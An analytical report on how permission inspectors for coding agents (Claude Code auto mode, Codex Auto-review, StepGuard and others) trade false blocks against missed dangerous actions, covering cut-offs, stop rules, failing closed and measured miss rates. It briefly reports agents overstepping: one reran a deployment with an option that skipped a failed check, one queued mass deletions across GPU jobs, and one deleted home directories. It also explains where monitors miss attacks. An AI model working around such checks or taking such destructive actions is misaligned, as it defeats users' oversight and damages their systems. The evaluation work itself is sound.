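Moving the cut-off is a poor way to fix one rule that causes false positives, because it affects other rules too. DefenseClaw has a high-severity rule for environment files, which hold a project's settings and often its passwords. Suppose it also matched `.env.example`, a template without real passwords, and blocked Ana's agent several times a day. Raising the block level to 4 would end the interruptions, but it would also stop the other 66 high-severity rules from blocking. Narrowing the pattern to ignore the template would end them and leave all other blocking unchanged. Lowering that one rule to medium would also end them, but then a call that read the real passwords would only raise an alert.

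The errors of *StepGuard* (2026), a model trained to check each step an agent takes, suggest that this situation is common. Of its 307 false positives, 134 were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and in another 79 the agent had met something suspicious but handled it safely. A higher cut-off might let some of these calls through, but it could also let through dangerous uses of the same tools. A better approach would be to give the guard information that distinguishes harmless uses from dangerous ones, such as what the user had authorised.

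Small adjustments to a cut-off may also have no effect. *POLAR* (2026) describes an inspector that scores a plan by its lowest-scoring step and admits the plan if that score is at least 0.80. The 979 admitted plans had only four different scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Raising the cut-off to 0.82 would reject 105 of them, and raising it to 0.85 would reject no more. A cut-off of 0.86 would reject 316. DefenseClaw's ranks are even coarser, so an operator may find no level between one that blocks too many calls and one that blocks too few.

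#### Exceptions

Cisco lets operators make exceptions for particular findings, remove irrelevant metadata before the model judge reads it, and set how many pieces of personal data a tool's output must contain to raise an alert. The last option would let an agent look up one customer's address without raising an alert, but still flag a download of the whole customer list.

An exception can hide a dangerous call that happens to match it. One policy in Cisco's *Examples* records a signed entry whenever an exception suppresses a high or critical verdict. The entry names the rule and who suppressed it, so someone can review the exceptions later.

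#### Separate cut-offs

The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong block or a missed attack would do, so it makes sense to set it by type of action or by place. Cisco's *Actions matrix* blocks high-severity findings in a tool call but only warns about them in a model's reply, on the grounds that cutting off a reply halfway is worse for the user than stopping a call before it starts. The published settings file has no such table, so an operator should test that the gateway applies one before relying on it.

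Cisco's *Examples* also recommends stricter settings for production than for development, where mistakes do less harm. The idea is sound, but the sample configuration uses a setting called `action_threshold`, which the tuning guide says doesn't exist. An operator who copied it could wrongly believe they had lowered the cut-off for production.

#### A second check

A second check can raise precision and reduce wrong blocks with only a small loss in detection if it uses information or reasoning that the first check doesn't. Auto mode's second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's wrong blocks and about 11% of its correct ones. Anthropic gives no figures for the first stage with a milder instruction, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning and how much from blocking less readily.

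DefenseClaw similarly lets an operator add a model judge to review tool calls alongside the fixed rules, but the judge is off by default because each review costs money. The judge costs less to run if the rules go first and it reviews mainly the calls they flag.

### What Parallax's strictest setting gained

In the test described earlier, *Parallax* stopped all 280 attacks in its strictest configuration but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. In its default configuration, it stopped 277 attacks (98.9%) and blocked no legitimate actions.

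The prompt-injection classifier caused 14 of the 18 wrong blocks, and the settings differ in which actions it checks. The default skips it for seven types of action, including writing, moving and deleting files, sending email and making web requests, and sends those actions to a language model for review. The strict setting runs the classifier on every action. The classifier flagged the 14 legitimate actions as prompt injections with a confidence of 1.00, and the limit for blocking was 0.85. Turning it off for the action types it misjudged helped, whereas raising the limit would have made little difference because the scores were already at the maximum.

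The other four wrong blocks were of shell commands, which follow the same path in both settings. Parallax's developer, Joel Fokou, attributes them to the reviewing model, whose output can vary for the same input. This variation probably also explains part of the gain in detection. The default setting let through the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible-looking address and the shell command `env`, which prints a program's settings. The classifier could explain why the strict setting caught the first two. But `env` is a shell command, so the strict setting probably caught it only because the reviewing model's output varied.

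The stricter setting itself therefore seems to have blocked 14 more legitimate actions in 50 and caught two more attacks in 280. If 10 in 10,000 calls were dangerous, it would wrongly block about 2,800 more calls and catch 0.07 more dangerous ones. To justify that, one missed harm would have to be at least as bad as about 39,000 wrong blocks. The samples are far too small for a precise figure, and Fokou had already added rules to close gaps that testing revealed, which left few additional attacks for the stricter setting to catch. Even so, the trade-off is much worse than the one between auto mode's two stages.

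The default setting relies more on the reviewing model, which by default handles at most 100 requests a day. An agent that writes and moves many files could reach that limit, and Parallax would then rely only on its fixed rules and the classifier.

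## What happens after a block, and when should a session stop?

When an inspector blocks a call, the agent usually keeps working. Its software returns the refusal to the model in place of the tool's output. The model might then try to get the same result another way, so Claude Code and Codex attach an instruction to the refusal. Both also count refusals and respond differently when there are too many.

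### Instructions after a block

After a block, Anthropic tells the agent in Claude Code to treat the boundary in good faith, find a safer path and not try to get around the block. OpenAI instructs Codex in more detail not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, indirect execution or a way around the policy. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

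Without such an instruction, an agent could easily treat a refusal as another technical error to fix. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check.

Some second attempts at the same outcome are legitimate, though, such as repeating a blocked deletion with the path written out instead of held in a variable. The deletion is the same, but the judge can now identify what it would remove, whereas a workaround makes the action harder to check.

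Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex continued after a denial and found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They don't explain how they decided what was acceptable. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer path after four of seven denials and asked the user after the other three.

Anthropic doesn't report how often agents recover after a block, but it describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands, and Claude then either found a safer path or checked with the user. Anthropic chose this case as an example of success, so it is weak evidence of how often agents recover this well.

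The agent's chances of recovering from a block probably depend on how much information the refusal includes. Codex returns the reviewer's reasons. In most sessions, Claude Code now returns only the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The name indicates what kind of harm the judge suspected, but not which fact the judge was missing.

The user can also correct a wrong block. Both products keep a list of recent denials, and the user can approve one for a retry. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends choosing a fix based on the cause. If the agent will need a blocked destination throughout the task, the user can add it to the list of trusted systems. If the user wants a command to run without review from then on, they can add an allow rule. For a one-off action, stating the intention in the next message is enough.

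### The stop rules

A session stop rule halts the agent or calls in a person after a set number of blocks. Both companies set one limit for consecutive blocks and another for blocks over a longer stretch. The Codex column gives the limits as of May 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks over a longer stretch | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
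| What resets the count in a row | Any allowed action | Any review that doesn't end in a denial |
| What happens at the limit | Auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts | Codex shows a warning and ends the turn |

A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next. In Claude Code, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either of Claude Code's limits.

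The longer limit is meant to catch an agent that mixes refused actions with permitted ones and so may never reach three blocks in a row. Codex uses a rate of one denial in every five reviews. Claude Code uses a running total of 20 blocks, which a long enough session will reach through false positives alone. At auto mode's published false-positive rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 legitimate calls, or more than two weeks of work at 300 calls a day, so few sessions should reach the limit this way.

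#### Why stop at all

Anthropic describes the limits as a backstop against an overeager or hijacked agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI stops an agent after repeated denials so that it is less likely to try to game the reviewer.

Repeated attempts are a problem because no judge catches everything. If a judge missed each attempt at an overeager action independently at auto mode's rate of 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 84% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because a judge that catches one command is likely to catch a similar one. But its verdicts can vary, and a stop rule limits how many attempts the agent gets.

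The limits also bring in a person when the inspector is wrong. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the judge lacks context about the user's infrastructure. Suppose Ana's agent has to upload a build to her company's storage, but the judge has no information showing that the company owns it. The judge will probably block every attempt, however the agent writes the command. The agent can't fix this, but Ana can by adding one sentence that says the storage belongs to her company.

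Three blocks in a row don't show whether the agent or the judge is wrong, so the person has to work that out. People may do this badly, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A prompt after three blocks is rarer than an ordinary one and might get more attention, but neither company has published a test of this.

#### Sessions with nobody present

Developers often run agents unattended, for example overnight or as part of an automated build. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached either limit. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that by September the blocked action still didn't run, but Claude kept working unless the developer had supplied a tool that answers permission prompts.

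An unattended agent can therefore keep attempting refused actions, with only the judge's verdict on each attempt to stop it. A developer who wants the run to end after a set number of denials could use Claude Code's hook for reacting to them. Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the change, but a plausible one is that the old rule would have ended many legitimate runs.

### How often would the rule stop legitimate work?

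Suppose an agent does only legitimate work, the judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of its calls, and three blocks in a row trigger a stop. If the errors were independent, the chance that any given call would start a run of three wrong blocks would be:

0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000000064

That is about 6 in 100 million. Over 1,000 calls, the chance of a false stop would be about 1 in 16,000, so most users would never see one.

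But the errors are unlikely to be independent. After a wrong block the agent usually tries something similar, and the judge still lacks the fact that caused the first mistake. Suppose it wrongly blocks half of all retries that follow a wrong block. This is an assumption, as neither company publishes the figure. The chance per starting call is then:

0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.001

The chance of at least one false stop in 1,000 calls is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Those 1,000 calls produce about four initial wrong blocks, and one in four of those grows into a run of three.

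The table keeps the average false-positive rate at 0.4% and changes only the chance that the judge also blocks a retry.

| Chance that a retry is blocked too | Chance of a false stop in 1,000 calls |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent errors) | 0.006% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 92% |

The same average rate can therefore produce almost no false stops or one in nearly every long run. The retry chance has such a large effect because it is multiplied in twice. Halving the average rate to 0.2% would cut the 63% chance of a false stop to 39%, while halving the retry chance to 25% would cut it to 22%.

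The 63% chance of a false stop may be too high, because Anthropic's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks comes from real traffic and may already include blocked retries. If half of all retries fail, each initial wrong block accounts for 1.75 blocks on average before the agent succeeds or the session stops. The rate of initial wrong blocks would then be about 0.23%, and the chance of a false stop about 44%. OpenAI's finding that Codex recovers from more than half of denials also suggests that the chance of one block leading to another is below 50%, since some of the remaining agents ask the user instead of retrying. But that finding covers both correct and wrong denials, so it doesn't establish the rate for wrong ones.

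There is better evidence that the errors are correlated. Anthropic thinks repeated blocks usually come from missing context, and in September 2026 Claude Code also reused some verdicts. If the judge denied a sandboxed command's connection to a network address after evaluating it, that denial stood for the rest of the turn, or for the rest of the run if nobody was present. One wrong verdict about a package registry, a server from which programs download code libraries, could have blocked every later download from it. By late November, the judge was reviewing the addresses together with each command that needed them.

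The best remedy is to give the judge the missing fact. After Claude Code has blocked several actions for a user who hasn't described any trusted systems, it offers to draft a description from the project's files and recent commands. Raising the limit on consecutive blocks would help less. If each retry has a 50% chance of being blocked, stopping at four blocks in a row would still leave a 39% chance of a false stop in 1,000 calls, and it would give a dangerous agent one more attempt.

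### When the inspector gives no verdict

A model judge can time out, lose its connection or return an answer the software can't read. The software must then either run the call unreviewed (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

If the judge is unavailable, Claude Code fails closed, meaning it denies the action. It also gives Claude the reason, for example that the judge was overloaded, and Claude usually retries on its own. Work that doesn't need the judge, such as reading files, can continue during an outage.

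Codex seems to do the same. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* reproduces the description of a March 2026 change to Codex's code, made before Auto-review's release, in which the reviewer fails closed on a timeout, a failed start, unreadable output or any other error. OpenAI's later documentation says Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

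Failing closed can be disruptive. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made every request to the judge fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed checking until the token was renewed. Claude Code now renews the token and retries once.

The cost rule from the previous section gives a rough comparison. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, failing closed delays 999 legitimate calls for each dangerous one it stops. If each delay lasts ten seconds, failing closed is worthwhile when a missed dangerous call would do more damage than losing about three hours of work. In a long outage, each call might be delayed by an hour, so the damage would have to exceed about 1,000 hours of work.

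This comparison assumes that failures are unrelated to danger, which may not be true. A conversation can grow too long for the judge to read, or contain text that makes a separate safety filter refuse the judge's request. Both depend partly on what the agent has read, and an attacker may have written some of that. If the inspector failed open, an attacker who could make it fail could get past it. This is a strong reason to fail closed for any action that could do lasting damage.

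Some products can fall back on another check, as Parallax does when its reviewing model reaches its daily limit. If the conversation is too long for the judge and the software can't shorten it, Claude Code asks the user instead. In an unattended run, the action doesn't go ahead, but the run continues.

An inspector's failures also shouldn't count towards the stop rule, since they aren't evidence that the agent is misbehaving. When the safety filter refused the judge's request, Claude Code used to send Claude the same message as for a real block and add one to the count. It now leaves these refusals out of the count and sends Claude a message to move on to other tasks, because the same conversation would trigger the filter again.

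Inspector outages need a separate limit, because otherwise the agent may keep retrying without getting anything done. When Anthropic's servers review the actions, Claude Code ends the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. In an unattended session, this ends the whole run with an error, whereas 20 blocked actions do not.

The review of a subagent's finished work is an exception to failing closed. If the judge is unavailable, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The subagent has already acted by then, so withholding the report couldn't undo any harm.

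## What do wrongly blocked actions cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their judges seldom block legitimate work, but they calculate their rates from different totals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls in the company's internal traffic. For OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the Codex sandbox that users had approved, so it refused 0.9%. They also report an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions, which leaves 0.07%. OpenAI's rate is about twice Anthropic's by the first figure and about a sixth of it by the second.

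### How a sandbox shrinks the count

OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions shows how one reviewer can have two such different rates. Of those actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review, so the reviewer could not wrongly block them. It examined the other 720 and denied seven, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions.

If the reviewer had examined every action and refused the same share, it would have denied about 97. The real number would probably be lower, because the 720 actions were the ones that needed the network or files outside the project, and most of the rest would have been easier to approve. The sandbox is still a large part of why wrong blocks are rare. It also meant that each of the 720 actions needed a request and a review before it could run, which the rates don't include.

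The same arithmetic applies to Claude Code, where file reads and most edits inside the project skip the judge. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, the judge would wrongly block 40 actions if it checked all 10,000, and about three if it checked only 720.

OpenAI's figures aren't strictly false-positive rates either. The 0.9% may include dangerous commands that users had approved without careful review, and the seven denials in the snapshot may include correct ones.

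### From calls to sessions

Even when few calls are wrongly blocked, most long sessions can contain at least one wrong block. If each checked call has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block in *n* checked calls is 1 − 0.996^*n*. The table shows this chance alongside the same calculation for OpenAI's 0.07% rate, which covers all denials, right or wrong.

| Length of session | At least one wrong block, at 0.4% of checked calls | At least one denial, at 0.07% of all actions |
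|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 33% | 7% |
| 500 | 87% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50% |

These chances assume that wrong blocks are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, so more sessions would have none and a few would have several.

The closest thing to a published check on this is in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which reports a customer's count. A team at Gusto, a technology company serving small and medium-sized businesses, found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, wrong blocks alone would produce that share if sessions had about 26 checked calls each. Gusto's sessions may well be that short. One engineer on the team had started 2,425 of them since December, around ten a day, and a colleague in another team works in bursts of twenty minutes. If the sessions were much longer,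 Gusto's rate of wrong blocks would have to be lower than Anthropic's, or the blocks would have to be concentrated in a few sessions.

Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the judge is useful without holding up legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish that, because nobody separated the correct denials from the wrong ones. The second engineer said the judge had been right to stop him, but his account comes from a customer story on the vendor's website, which is unlikely to include complaints. When Snowflake reviewed the sessions its own detector had flagged, 92% turned out to be authorised work.

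The next table lists these figures alongside others from earlier sections and one from *StepGuard*, which tested its guard model on 100 hand-checked session records.

| System | Flagged, blocked or denied | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | 0.07% | All actions in OpenAI's internal use, with correct denials included |
| Auto mode | 0.4% | Tool calls in Anthropic's internal traffic |
| Auto-review | 0.9% | Requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
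| CARE | 0.9% | 329 harmless shell commands |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.3% | 133 legitimate actions in hand-written scenarios, many resembling dangerous ones |
| StepShield's model judge | 5.6% | Harmless cases in a test set |
| Auto mode at Gusto | About 10% | Sessions with any denial, correct or not |
| StepGuard | 24% | 50 safe session records, half of them containing an attack |

The highest figure, StepGuard's, is more than 300 times the lowest, Auto-review's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Half of StepGuard's 50 safe records were hard cases in which someone had attempted an attack but the agent had done nothing unsafe. Hardly any of the actions behind OpenAI's 0.07% for Auto-review would have been hard cases of this kind. A team choosing between two inspectors would learn more by running both on the same week of its own calls than from this table.

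### Which legitimate work gets blocked

The researchers behind *StepGuard* also looked at what their model gets wrong. They went through all 575 of its errors on five test sets by hand and assigned each to one main cause. The 307 false positives broke down as follows:

| Main cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | 43.6% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 79 | 25.7% |
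| Poor workmanship mistaken for danger | 64 | 20.8% |
| Authorised action on an outside system | 10 | 3.3% |
| Broad but authorised scope | 5 | 1.6% |
| Other | 15 | 4.9% |

The largest group is a problem for coding agents, which routinely use the shell and the code repository. The researchers had designed the training to prevent these errors. For 15 sensitive tools, including the shell and two payment services, they paired each dangerous call in the training data with an authorised call to the same tool.

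One published case, which StepGuard classified correctly, shows how the second kind of error could arise. A user asked an agent to publish a trading signal for a company's shares and added a line telling it to announce a fraud investigation instead. The agent ignored that line and published the real signal. A guard that reacted to the suspicious text would have blocked a harmless message. The third group is the most wasteful because blocking an agent that has only planned badly or included something irrelevant protects nobody.

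StepGuard's 268 misses were spread more evenly across undetected malicious intent, misinterpreted tools, breaches of authorisation or privacy, harm that built up over several steps, and prompt injections that depended on context.

These percentages come from test sets that contain far more attacks and sensitive operations than a normal working day. StepGuard made some of the errors when judging whole sessions that had already finished, so there was no call left to block.

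### The Codex rollback of July 2026

A rate of wrong blocks belongs to one version of an inspector, and a change to a prompt can alter it overnight. OpenAI seems to have run into this in July 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) dates the stable release of that version to 9 July. Four days later came version 0.144.2. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, quotes its release note, which says that OpenAI restored Auto-review's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour after "rolling back a prompting regression". (Guardian is the note's name for the reviewer.)

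The quoted note supports only the claim that a change to the reviewer's prompting made something worse and that OpenAI reversed it. Vaughan adds that the change arrived with 0.144.0 and that the reviewer then treated ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. This is plausible, because a push sends code to another machine, but the note doesn't mention pushes or give the number of affected users. His post also collects complaints from security engineers and system administrators whose sessions Codex had interrupted. These aren't evidence about Auto-review's error rate, because he says they concern a separate classifier, which looks for signs of hacking in the conversation and can hide a response or pass the request to a weaker model.

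Vaughan is right that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is an improvement, but a simple test would catch a large regression. OpenAI already had a sample of requests that users had approved in March. Suppose a team keeps 2,000 such requests and its reviewer normally refuses 0.9% of them, or 18. If a new prompt doubled that rate, the reviewer would refuse about 36, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The test would work only if the sample included the kind of action that the new prompt affected, such as a push to a private repository.

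### Tasks that don't get finished

The number of wrong blocks is a poor measure of their effect, because an agent may get around a block harmlessly or may have to abandon the task. The *StepGuard* experiments measured the effect more directly by giving the same agent the same tasks with different guards and recording the percentage of legitimate tasks it completed.

| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
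|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| TS-Guard | 92.8 | 70.0 | 58.4 |
| StepGuard | 90.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 85.3 | 70.0 | 18.7 |

On AgentDojo, which covers everyday jobs such as email and travel booking, two of the three guards did not lower task completion. The agent did slightly better with them, though that may be chance. All three guards lowered completion on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. On AgentHarm, which is built around openly malicious requests, the agent finished fewer than one in five legitimate tasks with ShieldAgent-THU. The paper's headline result for StepGuard, a drop of 2.8 points, is the average over AgentDojo and AgentDyn and leaves out the 18-point drop on AgentHarm.

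A change in training gives better evidence that wrong blocks caused at least some of these losses. An earlier version of StepGuard was more accurate on dangerous actions than on safe ones, so the researchers gave more weight during training to whichever kind it was getting wrong. Task completion rose by 5.4 percentage points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, to the levels in the table. The share of successful attacks rose by 0.3 percentage points on each. That is a very good trade unless a successful attack is many times worse than an unfinished task.

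A wrong block can waste much more time when nobody is there to approve the command. If Ana is at her desk, she may lose a minute approving it. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three proposed code changes in the morning. Wrongly blocking an essential step early in such a run might waste the whole night. Under the cost rule, that would seem to be a reason for a higher cut-off when nobody is present. But a missed harm is also worse then, because nobody is there to notice it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

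### Delay and tokens

Even an inspector that made no mistakes would slow the agent down, because it has to check legitimate calls too. *StepGuard* took 0.6 seconds per call on AgentDojo. With a little over four calls per task, that came to 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the time the agent spent on each task. ShieldAgent-THU took 0.9 seconds per call and 12% of the task time, partly because it had more calls to check.

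At 0.6 seconds per check, an agent that makes 300 calls a day spends three minutes waiting. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the checker would wrongly block about 1.2 of those calls, so if each wrong block wastes a minute, the checks themselves cause more delay. The user may not notice that delay, though, because each wait is short and the user may be doing something else. Fixed rules are much faster. At CARE's average of 2.3 milliseconds, 300 checks take less than a second.

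A model judge also uses tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. StepGuard wrote about 196 tokens per check, or nearly 59,000 over 300 calls. That excludes the text it had to read, which grows as the session gets longer. Anthropic describes auto mode's overhead as a small number of extra tokens per call and gives no figure. In August 2026 it stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for these extra tokens, and it planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers within about a month. A sandbox reduces the number of calls the judge has to check. If only 7.2% of actions needed review, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the judge would check about 22 calls a day instead of 300.

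### When people loosen the controls

The indirect harm may be larger than any of these. People who tire of a check tend to weaken it or turn it off, and then they lose its protection against dangerous actions.

The best evidence concerns permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of them, and 49.5% of active command-line users had their own allow rule for the shell in June 2026. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Some of the growth in allow rules probably occurs because a rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it.

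Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they object when the question seems worth their time, although a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach. The controlled study with paid testers gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without looking. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than developers do.

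Trębacz and colleagues describe the same pattern at OpenAI. Frustrated users write rules that are too broad, approve commands they don't understand, or switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and leaves only the model's own training to restrain the agent. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most commonly in Full Access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, and deleted the home directory by mistake. Sottiaux doesn't say why those users had chosen Full Access, so the deletions show the danger of working without the checks but not that fatigue led anyone to remove them.

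These figures don't transfer directly to automatic blocks. A prompt interrupts the user every time, usually over something harmless, whereas an agent can often handle a block by itself. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions, compared with three under Auto-review. Anthropic also collected its June figures before auto mode became the default, when many of those users were still answering prompts. Automatic checks are partly a remedy for this fatigue. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more proposed code changes, but this may overstate auto mode's effect because early adopters could already have been more productive.

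An automatic check that raises many false alarms could still lead people to stop using it. OpenAI warns that users will bypass an automated code reviewer that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome", and it accepted that its own reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. Code review happens after the work is done, so it is only loosely comparable to checking tool calls, but the same trade-off can be calculated for auto mode. Its stricter first stage alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions, while both stages together catch 83%. If the first stage's extra wrong blocks led more than about 11% of users to turn the check off, using that stage alone would stop fewer overeager actions across all users than using both.

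Neither company's announcement gives the number of people who have switched off an automatic check after a wrong block. The users Vorwerck interviewed had mostly made their checks stricter. Two had set Claude up so that it couldn't message colleagues or review their work without the user's involvement. The Gusto engineer who works in short bursts switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems so that he can check each call himself.

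## How many dangerous actions still get through?

Published failure rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 0% to 81%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests. Agents seldom do anything dangerous in ordinary work, so researchers collect past incidents, write artificial ones, or put an agent in situations where it is likely to overstep. Each method produces a different mix of obvious and subtle dangers, and researchers also disagree about which actions count as dangerous.

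### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic found that its judge missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The set includes only actions that an employee refused during a session or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that everyone overlooked. A judge might well overlook those too, so the miss rate for all overeager actions could be higher.

The sample is also small. Nine misses in 52 is a rate of 17.3%, but the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval).

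Anthropic gives a miss rate of 6.6% for the judge's first stage alone. That can't be a simple count from 52 actions, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since a model can give different verdicts on the same action, but its article doesn't say so. Averaging would even out those differences but wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the test would still cover only 52 actions.

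Anthropic's other test used 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, such as uploads of sensitive files and pushes to untrusted servers, many of them disguised. The judge missed 5.7%, with a 95% interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. That interval covers only sampling error. If the generated attempts were easier to spot than real ones, the figure would be too low for real attempts, and testing more generated ones wouldn't correct it.

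Trębacz and colleagues report Auto-review's recall on several sets of mostly synthetic cases:

| Test set | What counts as dangerous | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | Unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Selected prompt injections | Running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| All prompt injections | The same, plus destructive deletions and tampering with data | 90.2% | 9.8% |
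| MonitoringBench (hard) | Whole sessions from a benchmark for systems that monitor agents | 96.1% | 3.9% |

OpenAI reports the 99.3% in its main results and the 90.2% in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Some of the 9.8% may therefore not be real misses. But that would also mean that the test set includes harmless actions labelled as dangerous, which makes the 90.2% hard to interpret.

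MonitoringBench's scoring is lenient in a different way. It counts a session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even a harmless one. A reviewer that refused 1% of actions at random would be credited with catching about 40% of sessions with 50 actions each.

OpenAI's 90.3% recall on overeager actions and Anthropic's 83% don't show which judge is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases in any of their sets, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. Recall also covers only the requests that reach the reviewer, so a harmful deletion inside the Codex sandbox doesn't count as a miss.

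### AmPermBench

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 4 April 2026, eleven days after the preview began. It examined requests where the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. A request might not specify which items the agent should change, how many, or how much is at risk if it makes a mistake.

The study's benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for four everyday maintenance jobs: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services, and clearing out leftover build files. The first two resemble incidents in Anthropic's log. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, each job comes in 32 versions, which combine four levels of how specifically the prompt names the target, four levels of how much the action could affect, and two levels of risk.

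Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something. The researchers compared each verdict with a label for whether the action was safe, given what the prompt authorised. Claude Opus did the grading, which people checked. The table combines published totals with counts calculated from published percentages.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, let through | Legitimate, blocked | Legitimate, let through |
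|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the judge (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped the judge (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones, or 19.8%. Among only the actions that the judge reviewed, it let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

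Among the reviewed actions, the judge blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the legitimate ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. A stricter cut-off would probably have blocked more of both.

The judge was more likely to flag actions that looked more alarming. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 94.4% when the action affected a single item to 77.6% when it affected a broad selection. Its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% in the low-risk versions to 34.8% in the high-risk ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that most of the misses it examined came from misjudging consent rather than danger.

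Ji and colleagues emphasise file edits, which auto mode allows without review inside the project. The gap was largest when the task was to clear out build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent tended to edit the files that recorded the system's state instead. Real projects would more often have the right command installed, so the benchmark may overstate how many dangerous changes are made through file edits.

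Sending every edit to the judge would have helped only a little. If the judge had missed these edits at the same rate as the other actions, about 36 of the 51 dangerous ones would still have got through, and the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to 70%.

The study covers one agent model and the earliest version of auto mode. One session could produce several of the 253 actions, so they are not fully independent tests. Anthropic has since given the judge more information about the repository and now sends edits to certain project files for review. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of AmPermBench on the newer version.

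### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. (They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but Anthropic picked the 52 actions from its incidents. Only its false-positive rate comes from general traffic.)

The same judge can have very different miss rates depending on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose it misses 5% of obvious oversteps and 80% of subtle ones. It would miss about 17% of a set with 84 obvious and 16 subtle oversteps, but 80% of a set with only subtle ones.

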